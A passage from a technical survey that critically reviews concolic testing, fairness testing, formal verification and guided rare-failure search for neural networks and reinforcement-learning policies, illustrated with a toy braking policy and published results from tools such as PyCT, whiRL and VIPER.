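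The formula that led to this input contains no condition on the class. It only requires a different score to be the largest in the second row. This change matters to the network because the second position gave the first a weight of about 0.99 in the seed run and gives it practically none in the new one. The code compares the scores to find the largest, which it then subtracts from every score in the row as a safeguard. The comparison isn't needed to compute the weights, because subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged. Without this safeguard, the network would compute the same function, but PyCT would have no branches in the attention layer to negate.

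Because fixing the attention weights can lead to wrong solutions from the solver, Hong and colleagues count a success only if the original model gives the new input a different label than it gave the original input.

### The comparison with differential evolution

Hong and colleagues tested PyCT on five networks, using the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared it with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate changes, combines and selects them over many rounds, and uses only the model's outputs. Each tool had 15 minutes per image. They counted any change of label as a success, even if the original label was wrong.

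| Network | Parameters | Successes, differential evolution | Successes, PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 |
| Transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 |
| Total, of 500 | | 75 | 300 |

PyCT succeeded in 236 cases where differential evolution failed, and differential evolution succeeded in 11 where PyCT failed, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

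The quality of the baseline, differential evolution, is more doubtful. It found almost nothing new towards the end of the 15 minutes. Hong and colleagues suggest that it had used up its allowed queries or got stuck, and that more time would not necessarily have led to new attempts. A version that restarted from new random candidates might have done better.

PyCT also had very little to search. In each image it varied only one colour channel of one pixel, which it chose with SHAP. CIFAR-10 stores each channel with 256 levels of brightness, so a tester could try every level in 256 ordinary runs of the network. That should take a desktop computer seconds, whereas PyCT took between 272 and 500 seconds per image on average. Hong and colleagues do not report trying every level.

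Hong and colleagues did try random values for the pixel that SHAP selects, on the two-layer transformer. This succeeded in 1% to 5% of 100 tests, and they conclude that the choice of pixel does not explain PyCT's success. That conclusion is fair, but the result doesn't show that the solver is necessary, because they don't state how many random values each test used. If each test used only one, a success rate of 1% to 5% would mean that label-changing values fill 1% to 5% of the pixel's range, averaged over the images. A sweep in 256 steps would find any interval of such values wider than about 0.4% of the range, and might well match PyCT. If each test used hundreds of values, the low success rate would be real evidence that the solver finds values that sampling misses.

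A sweep quickly becomes impractical with more coordinates. Two coordinates have about 65,000 combinations of levels and five have about a trillion, so the solver's advantage should show in these larger searches. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, an earlier version of the study, Hong, Yu and colleagues reported 67 successful attacks on a one-layer transformer with one pixel and 6 with two. The revised version covers only one-pixel attacks.

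### Does ranking by influence help?

To rank the formulas in PyCT's queue, Hong and colleagues give each branch $b$ the priority

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\log_{10}\big(I_b + 10^{-12}\big) - \alpha\,\log_{10}(L_b + 1),$$

where $I_b$ is the average SHAP influence of the neurons connected with the branch and $L_b$ is the number of conditions that precede it on its path. With $\alpha = 0$, only influence counts. With $\alpha = 1$, only path length does, and the shortest path comes first.

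For ResNet18, whose layers do not form a simple chain, an estimate that requires less computation replaces SHAP in the hidden layers. This estimate multiplies the gradient at a neuron by the difference between the neuron's value and its average over the background images.

They compared orders on the two-layer transformer, with these results:

| Order of the queue | Successes, of 100 | Median time | Median path length |
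|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 56 | 468 s | 746 |
| Influence only ($\alpha = 0$) | 40 | 1,800 s (the limit) | 1,029 |
| Both ($\alpha = 0.6$) | 60 | 230 s | 285 |
| Path length only ($\alpha = 1$) | 60 | 239 s | 258 |

The run with $\alpha = 0.6$ matches one from a series with a time limit of 30 minutes per image, so that was evidently the limit here too. This would also explain why PyCT has 60 successes in this table and 54 in the previous one.

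Hong and colleagues' results suggest that the 60 successes and the halved median time came from ranking branches by path length, although they credit SHAP. Ranking by influence alone did worse than no ranking, because the most influential branches often came after long paths that took the solver too much time. Ranking by path length alone achieved as many successes as the best mixture, with a median time only about 8 seconds longer. The reported times also exclude the time spent computing the SHAP values, which Hong and colleagues did not log. If that took more than a few seconds per image, including it would eliminate the difference in the median. They also chose $\alpha = 0.6$ on the same 100 images, so even that small advantage may not hold for other images.

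SHAP may still have helped by choosing which coordinate to make symbolic. All the orders in the table used the coordinate it chose, so the comparison cannot show how much that choice helped.

### Searching for unfair decisions

Tests for individual discrimination have a clearer oracle than tests for changed image labels, because the two people being compared are identical apart from the protected attribute. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) used PyCT to search for discriminatory pairs in 25 networks for three datasets about income, bank marketing and credit.

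In the first experiment, PyCT started from a real person's data and made only the protected attribute symbolic. It found discrimination in 23 of the 25 networks, including five where Fairify, a constraint-based verification tool, found none. Fairify found discrimination in 19, including one that PyCT missed.

Fairify had 30 minutes per network, while PyCT's recorded times go up to 17 hours. Among the networks where PyCT's recorded time is below 30 minutes, it found discrimination in 20, barely more than Fairify. This comparison is still rough, because PyCT ran 30 processes in parallel and Huang and colleagues caution that the two times do not measure the same thing.

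Some of the solver's work here was also avoidable. On GC4, the credit network that PyCT missed, the protected attribute was sex. PyCT checked 1,500 people and sent the solver 15,000 formulas over a recorded 14.5 hours, and none of the formulas had a solution. If the data code sex with two values, running the network once more for each person with the other value would have answered the same question. Agarwal and colleagues check each of their test cases this way.

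The second experiment makes better use of the solver. Huang and colleagues built PyFair, which joins two copies of a network $C$ into one. Both copies receive the same ordinary attributes $n$, but the first gets the protected attributes $p$ and the second gets $p'$. The joint network outputs

$$\tilde{C}(p, n, p') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(p, n) \neq C(p', n), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

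Finding discrimination now means finding an input with $p \neq p'$ on which this output is 1. All the attributes can be symbolic, so the search is no longer limited to people in the data, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. In a toy network with one protected and one ordinary attribute, PyFair started from the values 0 and 5 and found on its seventh round that, when the ordinary attribute is 2, changing the protected attribute between 0 and 1 changes the decision.

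With several protected attributes at once, PyFair found discrimination in 15 of 17 joined networks, starting each time from a single random input. Many searches took a few minutes or less, but one took over 11 hours. PyFair found none in GC4, although Fairify had shown that some exists.

PyCT found some rare failures that random sampling missed. Huang and colleagues estimated how common discrimination was by drawing 100 people at random, changing the protected attribute to a random value, and repeating this 100 times. The estimate was 0% for four of the bank marketing networks, yet PyCT found discrimination in all four after checking between 13 and 590 people. This may be partly because PyCT can search the whole range of ages for each person, while the estimate used only one. The results also depend on restricting the solver to valid ages, since it may otherwise return a person who could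 not exist.

PyFair also found at least one case of discrimination in each of three networks that other researchers had retrained to remove it, though the searches took four to seven hours. Retraining had reduced the estimated rate of discrimination from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%.

Like other concolic searches, PyFair can also prove that no failure exists if it covers every path with exact constraints. To test this, Huang and colleagues took five credit networks and set all weights from the protected attribute to zero, which makes discrimination impossible. PyFair proved two of them fair, one in 40 seconds and the other just before the 30-minute limit, and ran out of time on the other three. These networks are fair by simple inspection of their weights, so the three timeouts suggest that such proofs are infeasible for most networks of practical interest.

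### The distance to large language models

The networks in the transformer study had between 0.1 and 15 million parameters, and the transformers among them had fewer than 400,000, while large language models have billions. Here too, size is a poor guide to difficulty, and the structure of the computation is a greater obstacle. PyCT succeeded most often on the two largest networks in the study.

The one-layer transformer turns each image into 1,024 positions, one per pixel. Finding the largest score in every row takes $1{,}024 \times 1{,}023$ comparisons per attention head, or about a million. If only one pixel is symbolic, most of these comparisons involve only fixed numbers and create no branches. But after the first attention layer, every position can depend on that pixel, so a second layer over all 1,024 positions could create up to about a million branches per head. The two-layer transformer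 avoids this by compressing the image to 16 positions before its second attention stage, which leaves 240 comparisons per head. A language model keeps all its positions through dozens of layers, and each layer would also add its own approximation because the solver treats the attention weights as fixed.

The inputs also differ, because a solver can set a pixel's brightness to any value between 0 and 1, while text consists of tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, and a list that a solver computes will almost never match an actual token. The tester would have to restrict the solver to existing tokens, which makes each symbolic position a choice among tens of thousands. The output is also text instead of one of ten labels, and each token of it takes another run of the network.

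Concolixir, the latest tool based on PyCT, uses a language model to generate inputs when the solver fails or the search stops making progress. It tests ordinary Python functions, not language models.

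## What changes when the network acts over many steps?

The solver found the braking policy's failure by choosing speed and distance freely. A real vehicle reaches each state from an earlier one, where the policy has already acted. The policy brakes once $g$ rises above 0.1, so the vehicle may never come near the corner of the input square where braking fails, which begins at $g \approx 0.9945$. A bad action in one state is a failure of the policy only if the vehicle can reach that state and the action then leads to harm.

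To find out, a tester needs a model of the environment. A simple one for the braking policy moves in equal time steps:

$$d' = d - 0.1\,s, \qquad s' = \begin{cases} s - 0.1 & \text{if the policy brakes,} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The obstacle stands still, the vehicle first detects it at $d = 1$, and contact occurs when $d$ reaches zero. A step without braking raises $g$ by $0.1s$, which is at most 0.1. A step with braking changes $g$ by $-0.1(1-s)$, so $g$ does not rise. Outside the failing corner, the policy leaves the brakes off only while $g$ is at most 0.1. Therefore $g$ never exceeds 0.2 on any approach, and the vehicle cannot reach the corner.

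This changes if an obstacle can appear suddenly at any distance. The vehicle may then be in the corner, where $d$ is at most 0.0055. It covers almost 0.1 in one step at that speed, so it hits the obstacle whether or not it brakes. The policy breaks its requirement in this state, but its action barely affects the outcome.

The model also shows a failure that the requirement does not rule out. At a speed of 0.1 or less, $g$ cannot exceed 0.1, so the policy never brakes again. Every approach therefore ends with the vehicle rolling into the obstacle at about a tenth of its top speed or less. The policy satisfies "brake whenever $g \geq 0.5$" the whole time, because $g$ never gets that high.

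### Requirements on a single decision

Many verification questions leave out the environment. The standard example is the aircraft system ACAS Xu. Madhukar (2022) notes in the lecture *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* that it used to be a 2 GB lookup table. The neural version has 45 small networks. Each receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading and the two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height determine which network the system uses next.

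The properties that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex give a range for each input and a condition on the output, so the solver needs one copy of the network and no model of flight. A proof covers every state in those ranges, including any that an aircraft can reach. A counterexample is weaker, because running the network on it confirms the advice but doesn't establish that two aircraft could ever get into that position.

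A proof about single decisions does not show that the whole encounter is safe. Each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course and helps determine which network is used next, so a series of individually reasonable turns could still end in a collision. To rule that out, the tester also has to model how the aircraft move.

Some tools measure how much of the input range violates a single-step property. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes one called ProVe, which keeps splitting the input range until the network's choice is clear in each part, then reports the share that violates the property. It does not need a model of how the environment behaves. For the braking policy, it would report 0.0015%, the share of the input square that the failing corner covers, although an actual approach to a standing obstacle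 has zero probability of reaching that corner.

### Copying the network once per step

Model checking is a way to search all the states that a system can pass through. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, apply it to policies with a tool called whiRL. A state $x$ is an input to the network. The user supplies a condition $I(x)$ for the starting states, a condition $B(x)$ for the bad ones, and a relation $T(x, x')$ that holds if the system can get from $x$ to $x'$ in one step. The solver then looks for a run of $k$ states:

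$$\exists x_1, \ldots, x_k: \quad I(x_1) \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \wedge \bigvee_{i=1}^{k} B(x_i).$$

The large symbols join many conditions with "and" and "or", so the formula is true only for a run with a legitimate start, legitimate steps and at least one bad state. Engineers call this bounded model checking because it covers only runs up to a chosen length.

The policy acts at every step, so whiRL represents $k$ steps with $k$ copies of the network and uses $T$ to link each copy's output to the next copy's input. If the network has $n$ ReLU neurons, the number of possible activation patterns rises from as many as $2^n$ to as many as $2^{kn}$. Each copy of the braking policy has three possible patterns, so ten steps allow up to $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations. $I$, $T$ and $B$ must also be piecewise linear, since most solvers for networks accept only piecewise linear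 constraints.

Some requirements are met only if the system eventually reaches a good state. A run violates such a requirement if it returns to an earlier state without ever reaching a good one, because the system could repeat that loop forever. If the state contains a countdown, it can never repeat, so whiRL looks for a long stretch without a good state instead.

Eliyahu and colleagues tested three policies for computer systems. Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It sees three statistics on delays and lost data for each of its last ten decisions, 30 numbers in all. Pensieve selects one of six video qualities for the next few seconds of a stream. DeepRM decides which waiting job a computing cluster should start next. All three policies are small, and a tester can write requirements about their inputs because each input has a clear meaning. In *Towards Scalable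 Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) studied the same systems using whiRL 2.0, which can also prove that a requirement holds for runs of any length.

| System | Neurons | Requirement | Runs up to length $k$ (whiRL) | Runs of any length (whiRL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 48 | Eventually send faster on an excellent connection | violated at $k = 2$ | proved with $k = 2$ |
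| Aurora | 48 | Eventually send more slowly when much data is lost | no violation up to $k = 8$ | proved with $k = 5$ |
| Pensieve | 384 | Eventually leave the lowest quality when downloads are fast | violated for $k$ = 2 to 8 | not proved, since it fails |
| Pensieve | 384 | Do not keep choosing high quality when downloads are slow | no violation for $k$ = 2 to 8 | narrower version proved with $k = 1$ |
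| DeepRM | 20 | Start no job when all resources are in use | violated at $k = 1$ | violation proved to be general |

Solving time rises with the number of steps, most clearly for Aurora's behaviour when much data is lost. Although this network has only 48 neurons, the solver took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight, and it reached the 24-hour limit at nine. The method would be far too slow to find a failure that develops over hundreds of steps.

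### Counterexamples that the environment would not allow

An exact description of the internet would be too complicated, so where necessary Eliyahu and colleagues let $T$ allow transitions that could not really happen. For Aurora, $T$ requires two consecutive states to agree on the history they share, and the newest entry to match the sending rate that the policy chose. It does not model how the connection reacts to that rate, so the solver can return sequences of delays and losses that no real connection would produce.

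If the solver finds no violation up to length $k$ under a permissive $T$, none exists up to that length under the true one either. But a violation it does find may be spurious. The tester can check by starting a realistic simulator in the first state, letting the policy act, and seeing whether the bad state occurs. If it does, the failure is real, provided the simulator is accurate. Otherwise, the tester has ruled out only this run and has to tighten $T$ before running the solver again.

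A policy can also fail regardless of how the environment reacts. DeepRM's policy, for example, fails in a single decision when it tries to start a job on a fully occupied cluster. Amir and colleagues proved that if all waiting jobs are identical, the policy always ranks starting the second job in the queue above waiting, however busy the cluster is. The solver had therefore found ordinary behavior rather than a rare exception, and a few random tests with identical jobs and a full cluster would have revealed it.

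Eliyahu and colleagues also checked Aurora after each of seven rounds of training. The requirements that the final policy met already held after the first round, and those it broke had never held. The researchers suggest that the training reward penalizes some mistakes heavily and others hardly at all. These failures probably don't result from too little testing or training. The case studies are therefore better evidence that solvers can settle questions about small policies than that they can find rare failures. The policies they checked also differ from the originals. Aurora's network had smooth activation functions, which Eliyahu and colleagues replaced with ReLUs before retraining it, and Pensieve and DeepRM normally choose actions at random according to learned probabilities.

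The two papers report conflicting results for Aurora on an excellent connection. Eliyahu and colleagues report a run in which it keeps slowing down until it reaches the minimum rate. Amir and colleagues report a proof that it must speed up within two steps, which would make such a run impossible. Both require a positive output, so the wording of the requirement doesn't explain the conflict. The networks may come from different training runs, or "excellent" may allow different delays, since Amir and colleagues leave the delay limit as a parameter. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether Aurora as published has this problem.

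### Proofs for runs of any length

No number of copies can prove that a policy is safe forever, because the failure might occur one step later. Induction avoids this problem by starting from an arbitrary state. For a requirement that something bad never happens, the tester first shows that no run from a starting state becomes bad within $k$ steps. The tester then asks the solver for $k$ acceptable states in a row that lead to a bad one:

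$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \big(\neg B(x_i) \wedge T(x_i, x_{i+1})\big) \wedge B(x_{k+1}).$$

If no such sequence exists anywhere, the system can never reach a bad state. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses the same two parts, alternating between looking for violations and attempting a proof as $k$ grows.

For the braking policy, the bad states are the corner where $g \geq 0.9945$. Every approach begins at $d = 1$, where $g$ is at most zero. On a step from outside the corner, either the policy brakes and $g$ does not rise, or $g$ starts at 0.1 or below and ends at 0.2 or below. Neither kind of step enters the corner, so $k = 1$ is enough to exclude it for all time.

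Another requirement could be that the vehicle never touches the obstacle at a speed above 0.2. With $k = 1$, the solver returns a counterexample such as $s = 0.9$ and $d = 0.05$, where the policy brakes but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at a speed of 0.8. This counterexample is spurious because $g = 0.85$, which no approach can reach. The tester cannot start an ordinary replay because it has no route to that state. With a larger $k$, the counterexample must include more earlier steps. The vehicle must have been braking in each of them, losing 0.1 of speed each time, so at $k = 8$ it would have had to start above the maximum speed. The solver then finds no such sequence, and the proof succeeds.

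The longer proof is unnecessary if the tester has already shown that $g$ never exceeds 0.2, because contact at $d = 0$ then implies $s \leq 0.2$. A condition like this, which holds at the start and after every possible step, is called an invariant. Finding useful invariants is difficult in general, and no algorithm can do it for every system.

Amir and colleagues automate part of the work with binary search. For an excellent connection, they ask whether Aurora can ever reduce its rate by more than a given amount, then halve the range of possible answers until they know the limit to a chosen precision. Each question needs one copy of the network, and the search takes a few seconds. They use the same method to find how much data must be lost before Aurora is certain to slow down. Several Aurora policies earned about the same reward in training but followed different rules. Some failed to slow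 down only if the highest recent loss statistic was at least twice the lowest, while for others the absolute values mattered. These policies would behave differently on unfamiliar connections.

Induction extended the results for Aurora's behaviour under heavy losses from eight steps to all runs, though the proof took about 4.5 hours. The proof for Pensieve covers much less than its one-line description suggests. It assumes that the viewer has four seconds of video in reserve and that all eight recent downloads took the same time, somewhere between 4 and 15 seconds in steps of a tenth. It rules out only the highest quality. Since $k = 1$, the solver considered one decision at a time rather than a long sequence. The proof does not rule out failures that require uneven download times.

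### Grouping states instead of copying the network

Predicate abstraction divides the state space into a few groups and checks which groups can lead to which. A predicate is a condition on the state, such as $g \leq 0.2$, and each group contains all the states that satisfy the same predicates from a given list. With this one predicate, the braking policy has two groups. The solver checks whether the policy's action can lead from any state with $g \leq 0.2$ to one with $g > 0.2$. It can't, so the policy never enters the group that contains the failing corner.

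Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, adapted this established technique to neural policies. Each query covers a single step, so it contains one copy of the network however long the run. The number of steps no longer determines the running time, but the number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. In one of their experiments, on a sliding-tile puzzle, the running time was lowest with a medium number of predicates. With few predicates, each group was so large that the solver had trouble analysing the network on it, while with many there were too many groups.

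Vinzent and colleagues use a more detailed environment model than the minimum whiRL requires. The state must consist of whole numbers within fixed limits, and linear rules must describe when each action is possible and what it does. An action may have several possible outcomes. Whole numbers make the network harder to analyse, so they first let the solver use fractions. If that version has no solution, the step is impossible. If the solver returns $x = 2.5$, they run it again with $x \leq 2$ and with $x \geq 3$. They tested the method on driving a car around a racetrack, stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages, and it could outperform both listing every reachable state and copying the network once per step.

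In 2022, the predicates still had to be chosen by hand. A bad choice creates spurious paths. If the only predicate for the braking policy is $g \leq 0.05$, it divides the states into two groups. The vehicle can pass from the first group to the second, which contains both ordinary states and the failing corner. In the abstraction, the policy therefore appears able to fail, although the vehicle cannot get from those ordinary states to the failing corner.

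Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, using these spurious paths. Their tool starts without any predicates and repeats the following steps:

1. Search the groups for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. Ask the solver whether the actions on this path could lead to an unsafe state in the real state space, ignoring the policy. If not, add predicates that exclude the path.
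3. Otherwise, take one concrete path and run the policy on each of its states.
4. If the policy chooses every action on the path, report a real failure.
5. If the policy chooses a different action somewhere, add predicates that separate this state from others, and search again.

Suppose the tool proposes a path in which the vehicle starts at $s = 1$ and $d = 1$ and leaves the brakes off for ten steps. The environment allows this, and the vehicle ends at $d = 0$ with $g = 1$, inside the failing corner. In the replay, the vehicle reaches $d = 0.8$ after two steps. The policy's output is then $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$, so it brakes, and the proposed path is spurious. The solver has found another state in the same group, say $s = 1$ and $d = 0.9$, in which the policy leaves the brakes off. The tool adds a condition on $d$ that puts the two states in different groups.

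This replay takes much less computation than using the solver to check whether the network can follow the whole path from any starting state, which would require one copy of the network per step. A single replay tests only one starting state, so it can miss another that works. But the state space is finite and each round divides it further, so Vinzent and colleagues can prove that repeating the search eventually gives the right answer.

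The new predicates only compare one variable with a number. The braking policy's decision boundary is diagonal, because it depends on the difference between speed and distance, so the tool would have to approximate it with many small steps. Vinzent and colleagues acknowledge that describing such boundaries precisely remains an open problem. Even so, their tool was the only one in their experiments that proved any policy safe. They compared it with several methods in nuXmv, a general model checker, which was sometimes better at finding unsafe paths, and this matters to a tester who wants failures rather than proofs.

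These results apply to environments where the tool is given the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to include probabilities. This suits requirements that permit a small chance of failure. For example, wind may blow a drone off course under any policy, so no policy could meet a requirement that this never happen.

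### Replacing the policy with a decision tree

Another option is to avoid analysing the network by replacing it with a simpler agent, such as a decision tree. Eliyahu and colleagues mention this approach, which is called policy extraction. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. It runs the current tree in the environment, records the action the network would choose in each state, adds these state-action pairs to the training data and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

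The paths of a decision tree give constraints that are easy to solve, as in Agarwal and colleagues' fairness tests. The tester needs a simulator to train the tree and a piecewise-linear model to verify it over several steps. A tree with $L$ leaves can still produce up to $L^k$ sequences of leaves over $k$ steps, but $L$ may be only a few dozen, whereas the network has a vast number of activation patterns.

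A proof about the tree holds for the network only if the two agree everywhere, which imitation does not guarantee. For the braking policy, VIPER would gather states from approaches on which $g$ stays below 0.2. A tree trained on these states would learn to brake above 0.1, and nothing in them would teach it to stop braking near 0.9945, as the network does. The analysis would therefore miss this failure. If the owner installs the tree in the vehicle, the tree's behavior is an improvement. If the network still controls the vehicle, the tester has to replay every failure of the tree on the network, and the analysis won't reveal failures that only the network has.

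### Running the policy only where its decision matters

Model checking can also determine where to run a policy, without analyzing the policy's internals, as Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) show in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. Their method requires a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of states and the probability of every outcome of every action. It works with any policy that always chooses the same action in the same state.

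For each state, their method computes two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic estimate assumes the best possible action wherever the policy's choice is still unknown, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst. Let $e(x, a)$ be the optimistic estimate after taking action $a$ in state $x$. The importance of the state is the largest difference that a single action can make:

$$\text{rank}(x) = \max_{a, a'} \big(e(x, a) - e(x, a')\big).$$

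The method runs the policy in the highest-ranked states, removes from the model the actions the policy did not choose, and recomputes both estimates. A state counts as safe once its pessimistic estimate meets the required probability, and as failing once its optimistic estimate falls below that probability. The search ends if the two estimates are close in every state.

In the braking example, suppose an obstacle can appear at any distance and the requirement forbids contact at a speed above 0.2. At top speed, the vehicle can meet this requirement only if it starts braking while $d$ is greater than 0.49. One step without braking reduces $d$ by 0.1, so the decision matters when $d$ is between 0.49 and 0.59. Further away, the vehicle can still brake in the next step, and closer than that, it is too late to brake. The method runs the policy inside this band and in similar bands at lower speeds,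 and finds that the policy brakes. This result also covers all the states further away, because a vehicle that moves 0.1 per step cannot jump over a band 0.1 wide. The method never runs the policy in the corner where $h_2$ causes the failure, because no action there affects the outcome.

Pranger and colleagues' rule selects tests based on the consequences of an action, regardless of how the network arrives at it. Neuron coverage, by contrast, would require a test that activates $h_2$.

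They tried the method on three problems:

- In a small grid world with lava and slippery ground, the model has 196 states. After running one policy in only 33 of them, the method had classified 145 states as safe and 51 as failing. When it chose states at random but used the same model, it had to sample almost all of them. A second policy, which had trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible.
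- A drone flying between buildings in the wind has 25,517 states. The policies for the three weakest winds were safe wherever possible. The other two were unsafe in a further 15 and 775 states where a safe choice existed. For one wind level, ranking the states cut the total time from about 30 minutes to 4.5.
- The video game *Skiing* has about 2.2 million states. Here Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. This needed up to five times fewer tests than testing every important state, and the skier avoided obstacles unless it started too close to one.

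The drone policies are the most convincing case for finding unusual failures, because their designers had built them to be safe. The unsafe grid-world policy had always trained from the same starting point, but the method treats every state as a possible start, so the policy may never reach some of the 51 failing states in normal use. Finding those states is useful if someone might place the robot elsewhere, but their number does not estimate how often the robot falls into the lava.

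Grouping the skiing states means the method can no longer guarantee safety, because it tests only a fifth of each group and counts the whole group as safe if those states are safe. A policy that fails in one of a hundred similar states would pass this test about four times in five. It is plausible that a network behaves alike in most similar states, but rare failures often occur in the exceptions.

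### Could concolic testing follow a whole run?

Strict concolic testing of a policy in its environment would record the branches that both the network and the simulator take during a concrete run, then reverse one branch and solve for a new starting state. None of these methods does that. The 2023 tool by Vinzent and colleagues comes close, because it uses a concrete run of the policy to determine what to give the solver next. But it starts from a path through groups of states and refines the groups until it finds a proof or a failure, whereas a concolic search would start from a concrete run.

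The strict form would have an advantage over copying the network. Suppose the braking vehicle starts at $s = 0.08$ and $d = 1$, never brakes, and reaches the obstacle after 125 steps. At each step, the run fixes the states of two hidden neurons and one decision, which gives the tester 375 conditions. As long as the order of decisions stays the same, every later speed and distance is a linear function of the starting speed, so the solver has a linear programme with one unknown. The programme's size grows in proportion to the number of steps, while bounded model checking does not fix the pattern in any of its 125 copies of the network.

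The search would still have to choose among many sequences of decisions. To change what happens in step 100, the solver normally has to preserve all the branches before it. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons produces 100,000 neuron conditions over 100 steps, not counting the simulator's branches.

Real simulators also contain multiplication, friction, collisions and random numbers. The tester can record the random numbers and reuse them, or treat them as unknowns so that the solver can choose, for example, the gusts of wind. Products of unknowns are harder to handle. DART replaces one factor with its value in the concrete run. This would work here too, but each replacement introduces a small error that later steps can enlarge. After a few dozen steps, the replay might take a different series of actions from the one the solver predicted. The replay would still prevent false reports of failure,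 but the solver would be much less able to find inputs that produce a chosen series of actions.

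## How do concrete runs find failures too rare for random testing?

When a simulator is too complicated to write down as constraints, a tester can still run it. Each run starts from a test condition, such as the shape of a road or the pose of a robot. A guided search uses extra information to choose this condition rather than drawing it at random. That information may come from the scores of earlier runs, the failures of earlier versions of the agent, knowledge of what makes the task hard, or a learned model of the environment. Most of these searches choose only the start of a run, but adaptive stress testing also chooses disturbances during the run.

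These searches mostly treat the policy as a black box, so they work with any type of network. Like DART, they report only failures that occurred in a run, though here the run is in a simulator.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Training a program to predict which conditions cause failures requires examples of failure, and a good agent provides almost none. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested in 2018 fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Weaker versions of the same agent had fallen far more often during training, and the training log recorded how each episode started and ended. Uesato and colleagues used this log to train a second network, the failure predictor. Its inputs are the starting condition $x$ and a description $\theta$ of the agent's version, which gives the stage of training and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise in its actions. Its output $f(x,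 \theta)$ estimates the probability of failure.

To test the final agent, they set $\theta$ to its values and repeat three steps until a failure occurs:

1. Draw $n$ starting conditions from the usual distribution.
2. Compute the predicted failure probability of each, which takes very little time.
3. Run the agent on the condition with the highest prediction.

They explain the benefit of the weaker versions with a simplified case. Suppose the true failure probability is a product $a(x)\,b(\theta)$, where $a$ describes how difficult the condition is and $b$ how weak the agent is. If an earlier version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn $a$. Even a badly wrong estimate of $b$ for the final agent doesn't change the order of the candidates, because it multiplies each one's estimated failure probability by the same number.

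Selecting from $n$ random conditions in this way can make the search at most $n$ times faster than random testing. If the agent fails with probability $p$ on a random condition, even a perfect predictor can raise the chance of failure per run to at most $np$, because the largest of $n$ probabilities cannot exceed their sum. Uesato and colleagues used $n = 1{,}000$ in one environment and 10,000 in the other.

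The first environment was a car-racing simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall is a failure. In the second, a humanoid starts in a standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Five agents were tested in each environment. In the median case, the search took 5 runs to find a collision, while random testing took 1,000. For the humanoid, the search took 33 runs instead of 110,000. The median speed-ups were 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The humanoid search took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

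With $n = 10{,}000$, the predictor found the humanoid's fall in a median of 33 runs. By the limit above, no predictor could have found it in fewer than 11 runs on average, so this one came within a factor of three of a perfect ranking. Drawing ten times as many candidates reduced the median to 11 runs.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating every condition that had caused a failure in training, starting with the most recent. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all the conditions that had made it fail in training, though it still failed under others.

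The method relies on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in related places. The braking policy can illustrate this if each pair of speed and distance counts as one test. Suppose an earlier version had a threshold of 0.9 in its second neuron, where the final policy has 0.99. The earlier version fails when $g$ is at least about 0.904, which happens on about one random input in 217, so its log contains plenty of failures. A predictor trained on them should rank inputs by $g$. Running the final policy only on the input with the largest $g$ out of every 10,000 draws finds a failure after about seven runs on average, whereas random testing takes 65,000.

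Now suppose the earlier version had no such fault but braked too late, from $g = 0.6$ instead of 0.5. The predictor would give inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 the highest scores, and the search would keep testing them, although the final policy handles them correctly. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest also running random testing, which at most doubles the number of runs, but a rare failure would then take as long to find as with random testing alone.

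In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) independently tested the predictor on two controllers that brake a car in front of an obstacle. In the first scenario, only the car's speed varied, and random testing took an average of 10,738 runs per failure, compared with 6 for the predictor. The second scenario added a patch of road with different friction, and random testing averaged 22,252 runs per failure, compared with 36 for the predictor. The first scenario is easy to search, since testing speeds up to 100 miles per hour in steps of 0.1 would take only a thousand runs.

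They also found that the predictor's quality varied a lot from one training process to another. Agents do not improve steadily during training, so the failures of a late version may differ greatly from those of the final one. Uesato and colleagues had likewise seen the humanoid's reliability rise and fall during training.

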